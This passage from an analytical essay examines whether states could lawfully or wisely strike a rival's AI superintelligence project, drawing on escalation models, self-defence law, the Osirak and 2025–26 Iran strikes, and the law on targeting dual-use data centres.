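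If an alarm detects 80 per cent of attempts but is also set off by 20 per cent of harmless projects, half of all alarms are false when the rival makes an attempt 20 per cent of the time. Out of 100 occasions, the 20 attempts set off 16 alarms and the 80 harmless projects set off another 16. If the alarm improves to detect 95 per cent of attempts and is set off by only 5 per cent of harmless projects, the rival makes an attempt only 5 per cent of the time, and the number of alarms falls from 32 to between nine and ten. Better intelligence therefore leads to fewer attempts and fewer strikes. But half of all alarms are still false, because the rival becomes more careful as the alarm improves, so a government could invest heavily in intelligence and find each decision to strike as doubtful as before.

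This reasoning fits a secret government project better than it fits the gradual automation of a commercial laboratory, because the laboratory's managers may not respond to the threat of a strike. If they don't, better intelligence only makes alarms more reliable, as in the first model.

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that sees its rival's efforts and progress only imperfectly. Such a state can become more alarmed just because time has passed. Suppose it is sure its rival has a secret programme and gives the programme a 3 per cent chance of succeeding each month. After a year without news, it should think there is a 31 per cent chance that the programme has already succeeded, unless it expects that it would have heard about a success.

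*Arms Diffusion and War*, an earlier paper by Bas and Coe (2012), finds that when neither side has a new weapon, war is more likely if one side will probably get it first and both expect a war once somebody has it. When one side already has the weapon, war is more likely if the other side getting it would bring a large, likely and lasting shift in power. A race for superintelligence could meet the first set of conditions if one government were well ahead and both expected it to attack any project that tried to catch up.

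### How each side's fear feeds the other's

The leader may also be considering an attack, if only to disable the forces that could sabotage its project. Arnold describes how this could produce a spiral. Each side reasons that its rival will attack if the rival thinks that side is close to superintelligence, so it had better attack first. Each side also knows that the other is reasoning the same way.

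The strike model shows how little fear this takes. If the leader attacks first, the trailing state pays the costs of a conflict anyway and may lose its chance to stop the project. So if *s* is the chance that the leader is about to attack, striking first adds only *C*(1 − *s*) to the costs that the trailing state should expect. The condition for a strike becomes

*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*(1 − *s*)

After two signs, the left side is 27.4. This is below 30 but above 27, so a 10 per cent chance of being attacked is enough to make a strike worthwhile.

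Suppose that the trailing state is in this position and has decided to wait. The leader does not know this and puts its forces on alert as a precaution. The trailing state sees the alert, concludes that there is a 10 per cent chance of an attack, and now has a reason to strike. Within a few hours, the alert has created the danger that the leader wrongly feared, even though nothing about the AI project has changed. By Levy's definitions, the trailing state's motive has changed from prevention to preemption.

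Rendall and colleagues argue that because AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, two governments may disagree about who is stronger and enter a war that both expect to win. One of them might already have suffered a cyberattack without knowing it. The paper adds that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

The spiral depends on the advantage of moving first. If the trailing state could survive an attack and still stop the project as easily afterwards, it would lose nothing by waiting to see whether the attack came, and its threshold would return to 50 per cent. Protected forces and backup command systems would therefore make an ambiguous alert less dangerous.

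### Whether faster progress would be safer

Sarah Kreps argues in the Perry World House collection that it might be better to get through the ambiguous period quickly, since ambiguity causes so much of the danger. Kreps starts from what the political scientist Robert Jervis called the security dilemma. When a state arms to protect itself, others can't be sure that its purpose is defensive, so they arm too, and some may decide to strike before they fall behind. For example, early in the nuclear age, between 1945 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and went through repeated crises, including those over Berlin and Cuba.

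AI could prolong a period of uncertainty, but Kreps thinks a quick and fairly open advance to AGI would end it sooner. AGI might then help prevent wars by forecasting how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, so that leaders misjudge each other's intentions less often.

In the same collection, Miles Brundage sees the speed of AI progress as the danger. The Cold War became fairly stable only after years in which both sides developed theories of deterrence, opened lines of communication and learned to reassure each other. AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months, which might leave no time for these steps and push a frightened state to act on incomplete information. Competition also makes companies less careful. Brundage notes that developers once held back new models for many months, while the external testing they now describe typically lasts days or weeks.

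Kreps and Brundage may have different speeds in mind. Kreps, writing in 2025, expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, so a "fast" race could still have lasted a decade. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. It might be possible to build the institutions Brundage wants in a decade, but probably not in two years.

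Whether speed helps also depends on how much it raises the monthly risk of a mistaken attack. If each month of ambiguity carries a 1 per cent risk, the total risk is about 21 per cent over two years and about 6 per cent over six months, which supports Kreps. But if moving four times as fast also makes each month four times as dangerous, the risk over six months is about 22 per cent, roughly the same as over two years at the slower pace.

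Kreps's argument depends heavily on governments being able to follow test results, the scale of training runs and other indicators well enough to update their expectations. METR could not determine Anthropic's speedup precisely even from inside the company, so governments will not automatically have this ability. If research moves faster while each assessment takes as long as before, a trailing state will see fewer signs before the decisive moment. A slower race with the same openness would give it more signs and more time to check them. Speed has a clearer advantage only where governments have no prospect of getting better information, and there the end of the ambiguous period might surprise whichever side was behind.

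## Whether an uncertain threat can justify a strike

A government might decide that striking a rival's AI project is worth the risk and still have no legal right to do it. The test under international law is whether another state has attacked or is about to, and a project that might one day produce a weapon does not meet it. Most international lawyers would probably reject a strike based on any of the three triggers, although automated research comes closest to meeting the looser tests.

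### What the law requires

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against one another. The two main exceptions are force authorised by the Security Council and self-defence under Article 51, which preserves the right to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state that relies on Article 51 must report to the Council at once and use only force that is necessary to stop the attack and proportionate to that purpose.

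Lawyers disagree about whether a state must be attacked before it can lawfully use force. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic, as Middle East Eye reports, distinguishes three positions. The strictest allows force only after an attack has occurred, and a looser one also allows it when an attack is imminent. The loosest would allow force against threats further in the future, particularly threats to the state's existence, but Milanovic writes that most international lawyers consider this untenable. Hendrycks and colleagues call the response they expect under MAIM "preventive sabotage", which puts it in this third category.

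The usual test of imminence comes from a dispute over the American steamer *Caroline*. In 1837 British forces crossed from Canada into the United States and burned the ship, which had been supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It would also have to show that its forces had done nothing unreasonable or excessive.

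Some lawyers think this test makes states wait too long. A treatise quoted in *JUSTICE*, the journal of an association of Jewish lawyers, argues that no state can be expected to await a first attack that may destroy its ability to resist. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published a set of principles that define imminence more broadly. They tell a government to consider all the circumstances, including:

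- the nature and immediacy of the threat
- the probability of an attack
- whether the attack would belong to a continuing pattern of armed activity
- the likely scale of the attack and the harm it would do
- whether there will be later opportunities to act effectively with less harm to others

Under Bethlehem's principles, a government doesn't have to know where an attack will happen or exactly what form it will take, as long as it has a reasonable and objective basis for thinking one is imminent. But Bethlehem wrote them for attacks by terrorists and other non-state groups, and lawyers dispute whether they should apply between states.

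The last factor resembles the idea that a state may act when its "last window of opportunity" to defend itself is about to close. Michael Schmitt applies this test to Israel's 2025 attack on Iran in *Interpreting the Law of Self-Defense*, published on *Articles of War*, a legal blog at the US military academy at West Point. The *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to the law of cyber operations that Schmitt edited, also requires that the adversary be clearly committed to an attack.

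### Applying the tests to the three triggers

If a state may act only after an armed attack, all three triggers fail at once. The table applies the two looser tests.

| Trigger | *Caroline* standard | Bethlehem's factors |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Fails: no attack is about to begin, and there may be months to negotiate | Scale and a last opportunity could both count in favour, but the probability of an attack is too uncertain |
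| A surge in computing power | Fails: a large data centre takes a long time to build, which leaves time for other measures | Fails on nearly every factor, because most large data centres do commercial work |
| A declared superintelligence project | Fails: the rival has announced research, not an attack | Some evidence of what the rival wants to build, but little of any plan to attack, and later opportunities will remain |

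Automated research makes the strongest case for a strike, because the last chance to act might come while the rival is still doing research. But that is the last chance to stop the rival from becoming able to attack, and the legal test is whether it is the last chance to stop an attack. Japan also had limited time to act in 1904, before Russia finished the Trans-Siberian Railway, and a rule that accepted Japan's reason for war would let states attack over many ordinary projects.

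Even a government that was certain its rival had automated its research would not know that an attack was likely. If there is a 70 per cent chance that the research produces superintelligence, a 70 per cent chance that superintelligence then yields a disabling weapon, and a 30 per cent chance that the rival would use it, the chance of an attack is about 15 per cent. A frightened government might still find this too high to accept, given what it could lose. But it would be hard to call such an attack imminent, especially when METR could not settle from inside Anthropic whether research had sped up by a third or threefold.

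A government's declaration would be stronger grounds for a strike if it stated a hostile purpose, such as using superintelligence to disarm rivals, because it would supply much of the evidence of intent that the other triggers lack. The trailing state would still have to show that the leader could soon carry out the plan and that only force would prevent it.

Fearon's declining state fears having to accept worse terms, but worse terms, unlike an attack, give it no right to use force. A state that leads in AI might use that advantage to win every trade dispute and ruin its rival's position in the world without giving the rival a claim to self-defence.

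The law also limits what a state can threaten. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice reasoned that if a use of force would be illegal, declaring a readiness to use it is an illegal threat. A government that publicly threatened airstrikes if a rival crossed a red line would therefore probably break the Charter before launching any. The law on covert sabotage is less clear. A cyber operation that ruins a training run without physical damage may not count as "force", and lawyers disagree about where the boundary lies. A state may sometimes respond to another's unlawful act with a measure that would otherwise be unlawful, but no treaty forbids training a powerful model, so there would usually be no unlawful act to respond to. Article XII of the draft agreement by MIRI's researchers would create such a rule for its members, although the Charter prevails where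 it conflicts with another treaty.

A state with good evidence of a threat could take it to the Security Council. Iranians.global recounts Kofi Annan's position that good arguments for preventive force belong there, and that if the Council declines to act, there is by definition time for negotiation, deterrence and containment. That reasoning suits a slow threat better than a fast one. Going to the Council also offers little to the United States or China, the two leading AI powers, because each can veto a resolution against itself.

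### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet loaded with fuel. Iraq, unlike Israel, belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It had accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, which testified that its safeguards in Iraq had worked satisfactorily.

Israel's government claimed that Iraq meant to make atomic bombs with the reactor to use against Israel. It also said that the reactor would begin operating within months, and that bombing it after that would spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Israel was arguing that any later strike would do more harm to bystanders, a consideration that Bethlehem included as the last factor three decades later. But the deadline was for bombing the reactor safely. Iraq did not have a bomb and was not about to attack.

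The UN Security Council's *Resolution 487* (1981) condemned Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a "clear violation" of the Charter, recognised every state's right to peaceful nuclear development, and declared that Iraq was entitled to redress. It also called the attack a serious threat to the whole inspection system. The Council adopted it unanimously, with the support of the United States, Israel's closest ally.

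After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had spent much of the 1980s on a large secret effort to enrich uranium, so Israel had reason to worry about Saddam Hussein's ambitions. But the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011, from Iraqi sources, that Iraq had no covert weapons programme until the raid set one off. The raid also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. It may therefore have delayed an Iraqi bomb while making Iraq more determined to build one out of inspectors' sight.

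### Iran, 2025 and after

Inspectors knew much more about Iran's progress in 2025 than anyone had known about Iraq's intentions. The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program* explains that by late 2024 Iran could have enriched enough uranium for one weapon in two weeks or less. It would then probably have needed several months, or more than a year, to build a warhead and fit it to a missile. A government could call the threat two weeks away or a year away depending on which step it treated as the threshold.

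Iran's intentions were less clear. In March 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told Congress that American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. In June the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, said the agency could not provide assurance that Iran's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful (UN News, 2025). Both statements can be true, because inspectors may be unable to rule out a weapons programme that an intelligence agency doubts exists.

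Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. Both wrote to the Security Council under Article 51. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) describes their claims as anticipatory and collective self-defence, and finds neither persuasive. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, including its cities. Articles of War's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025) records that Iran also claimed self-defence.

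Milanovic called Israel's attack "almost certainly illegal", and a group of international law scholars said the same of both countries' strikes in a petition published by Völkerrechtsblog. *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law*, published by Articles of War, argued instead that Israel had lawfully answered an imminent attack. Other defenders relied on the earlier fighting between Israel and Iran, arguing that if the two were already at war, Israel did not need a new justification for each round. In the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, the law professor Mary Ellen O'Connell replied that an armed conflict requires organised fighting by both sides, and that there was none when Israel struck.

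Governments were more divided than in 1981. Just Security notes that several Western countries reacted in measured terms, and that the United States, France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself. This may mean states have become more tolerant of preventive force, but it is weak evidence that the law has changed. Allies often avoid condemning one another, and the United States could have vetoed any resolution against an attack it had joined.

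The bombing left outsiders knowing less about Iran's highly enriched uranium. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the attack destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but Iran has not said what happened to the uranium. The IAEA later estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent on the day the attack began, which Grossi has said could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but they have not been able to do so since the attack.

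On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day and they never went. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

This loss of information then affected a second decision to use force. PBS reported that by late February 2026 the IAEA had observed activity at the bombed enrichment sites but could not confirm its nature or purpose without access. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Arab News' *The interim US-Iran deal leaves the fate of Tehran's nuclear program* (2026) reports that President Trump gave preventing an Iranian bomb as a key reason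 for the war. The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* (2026) reports that three months of fighting barely changed the IAEA's assessment of the programme.

In June 2026 the two governments reached an interim agreement. Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reported that the agreement required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium and left the rest of the nuclear dispute to further talks. By November inspectors had still seen only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) quotes Iran's explanation that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was publicly threatening further attacks. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".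 Both sides may be right, since a government under threat can have both honest and dishonest reasons to hide its remaining uranium.

### Why AI would be a harder case

Inspectors can weigh enriched uranium and measure its purity, and they know roughly how much a bomb needs, so a government that strikes at 60 per cent enrichment can at least say how far its rival has come. Nobody can measure in the same way how far automated research is from producing a disabling weapon. Iran and Iraq had also promised not to build nuclear weapons, so other states could ask whether they were complying, but the United States and China have made no such promise about superintelligence.

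Israel and the United States were much stronger than their targets, not trailing them, and they attacked to keep a weaker state from gaining a weapon that might protect it. Their success in destroying buildings is weak evidence of what would happen if China bombed an American laboratory or the United States bombed a Chinese one. The target would have nuclear weapons, and a strike that risked nuclear war could hardly be proportionate to a threat that might never materialise.

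On these points, a trailing state would have a weaker legal case than the one Israel made in 1981, which all 15 members of the UN Security Council rejected. Its only stronger argument would be that a rival might go from AI research to dominance too fast for inspections or sanctions to work. That argument depends on the least certain timing estimates.

The aftermath of the strikes on Iran may be easier to apply to AI. Bombs destroyed large, fixed plants, but the enriched uranium that most worried the attackers, which takes up far less space, may have survived. An attack on an AI project could have a similar result, because a laboratory can store copies of a trained model far from the chips used to train it. The attacker would then have to find the copies and work out who was using them. Outside assessors might have known, but the attack would have given the rival a strong reason to expel them.

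### Whether seeking dominance is an act of war

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state's bid for total dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war, so a rival that threatens to disrupt the project is defending itself and is not the aggressor. They were answering Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who had called such threats "unilateral and coercive". They think those words better describe the bid for dominance.

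The argument for sabotage holds only if superintelligence would give its owner power over other states despite their nuclear weapons, which Fearon doubts. The rival's project must also be a real attempt to gain that power, and sabotage must be able to stop it without doing comparable harm. If all of this were true and the trailing state knew it, many people would find it hard to insist that the state wait to be defeated, whatever the UN Charter says.

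A bid for dominance is hard to identify. If pursuing superintelligence were by itself an act of war, China could already claim a right to attack based on the American laboratories' stated goals, and the United States could claim the same right against any Chinese laboratory with that aim. Hendrycks and Khoja describe a narrower case, a rival that is "bidding for complete power", but whether a rival is doing that depends on what it intends to do with its AI.

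They argue that a rival would give "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions if it fortified its project and refused all transparency and negotiation, even after other states had begun to interfere. Iran's conduct since 2025 shows why this test could mislead. Iran refuses inspections and cites the threat of attack as its reason. A government whose AI laboratory had been sabotaged could give the same reason, perhaps truthfully.

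Hendrycks and Khoja also expect opinion to change. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and say that governments may come to accept sabotage against superintelligence once they understand it. The forecast is plausible, and the mild Western reaction to the attack on Iran gives it some support. But a later change in opinion would not make an earlier strike lawful, and wide acceptance would not excuse an attack on a project that turned out to be harmless.

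Rehman and colleagues' objection also depends on facts about the target. A threat can be unilateral and coercive and still be justified, as threats made in self-defence often are. Their objection is strongest if the target is doing something it is entitled to do, such as building AI to cure diseases or sell software, and would be much weaker if the target planned to disarm everyone else. Mazarr's worry about ambiguous evidence applies in both cases, because even a state with good motives could start a war by mistake.

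William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, made a related objection in response to Stokes's report on military options against China. He warned of a war between two nuclear powers and called it "the height of recklessness" to strike data centres over how they might be used in future. His objection holds only if that future use is truly undecided and the danger of escalation is serious. Someone who accepts Hendrycks and Khoja's principle could still agree with him, because a government could think it right to destroy a real threat but reckless to adopt a rule that often leads it to strike harmless projects. Under the strictest rule in the earlier model of 1,000 projects, 23 per cent of strikes hit harmless ones.

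The philosopher Michael Walzer proposed a standard between these views in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He accepted that a state may sometimes strike first, but only if its enemy shows an obvious intent to injure it and is actively preparing to do so, and if waiting would greatly increase the risk. Walzer judged that Israel met this standard in 1967, when Egypt had massed troops on its border. Automated research might make waiting very dangerous, and a suspicious rival could call it preparation, but it would not show an intent to injure anyone.

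The fear that AI will escape everyone's control fits this standard even less well, because an accident requires no hostile intent. A plea of "necessity" can excuse some breaches of international law in the face of grave and imminent peril, but it cannot excuse aggression. A state that attacked a data centre because of a disputed forecast of extinction would also struggle to show that the peril was imminent and that an attack was the only way to prevent it.

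### Data centres that serve civilians

In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran reportedly bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. This is a precedent for targeting commercial data centres, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) predicts that they will attract more attention from adversaries who want to harm a rival. But the attacks were part of a war that had begun in February, not an effort to stop a superintelligence project, so they are not a precedent for starting a war over AI.

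Once a war has begun, a separate body of law governs what each side may attack, regardless of who was right to start fighting. An attacker may aim only at military objectives. A building is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A data centre used to plan air raids would qualify, but one used only to process payments and store hospital records would not, even if an enemy country's company owned it.

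Many data centres do both military and civilian work. Military use can make such a data centre a lawful target, but the attacker must still take precautions to spare civilians, and must call off the attack if the expected harm to them would be excessive relative to the military advantage. Counting only the people inside would probably understate that harm, because a data centre with few staff on site may serve banks, emergency services and hospitals in several countries. The attacker may not know which of them have a backup.

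A laboratory that has automated its research is harder to classify than a military cloud service, because its models may contribute nothing to current fighting. The word "purpose" covers intended future use, so a factory can become a target before it delivers its first tank. But the attacker needs evidence of that intention, and a military advantage that depends on a chain of guesses about superintelligence is hardly "definite". The trailing state would again not know what the leader means to do with the result, as it did not when it claimed self-defence.

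Attacking the people who work on an AI project raises a further legal problem. AI researchers at a commercial company are civilians, and ordinary research would not normally count as taking a direct part in hostilities. When Israel attacked nuclear scientists as well as buildings in June 2025, lawyers disputed whether attacking the scientists was lawful.

Companies could reduce the danger to the public by running advanced research at separate sites, away from the chips that serve hospitals and banks. These sites would be easier to inspect, because inspectors would see less unrelated business. But they would also be easier to attack, and a rival could more plausibly describe the civilian harm as small. Unless inspections came with it, the separation would remove one of the strongest reasons for restraint.
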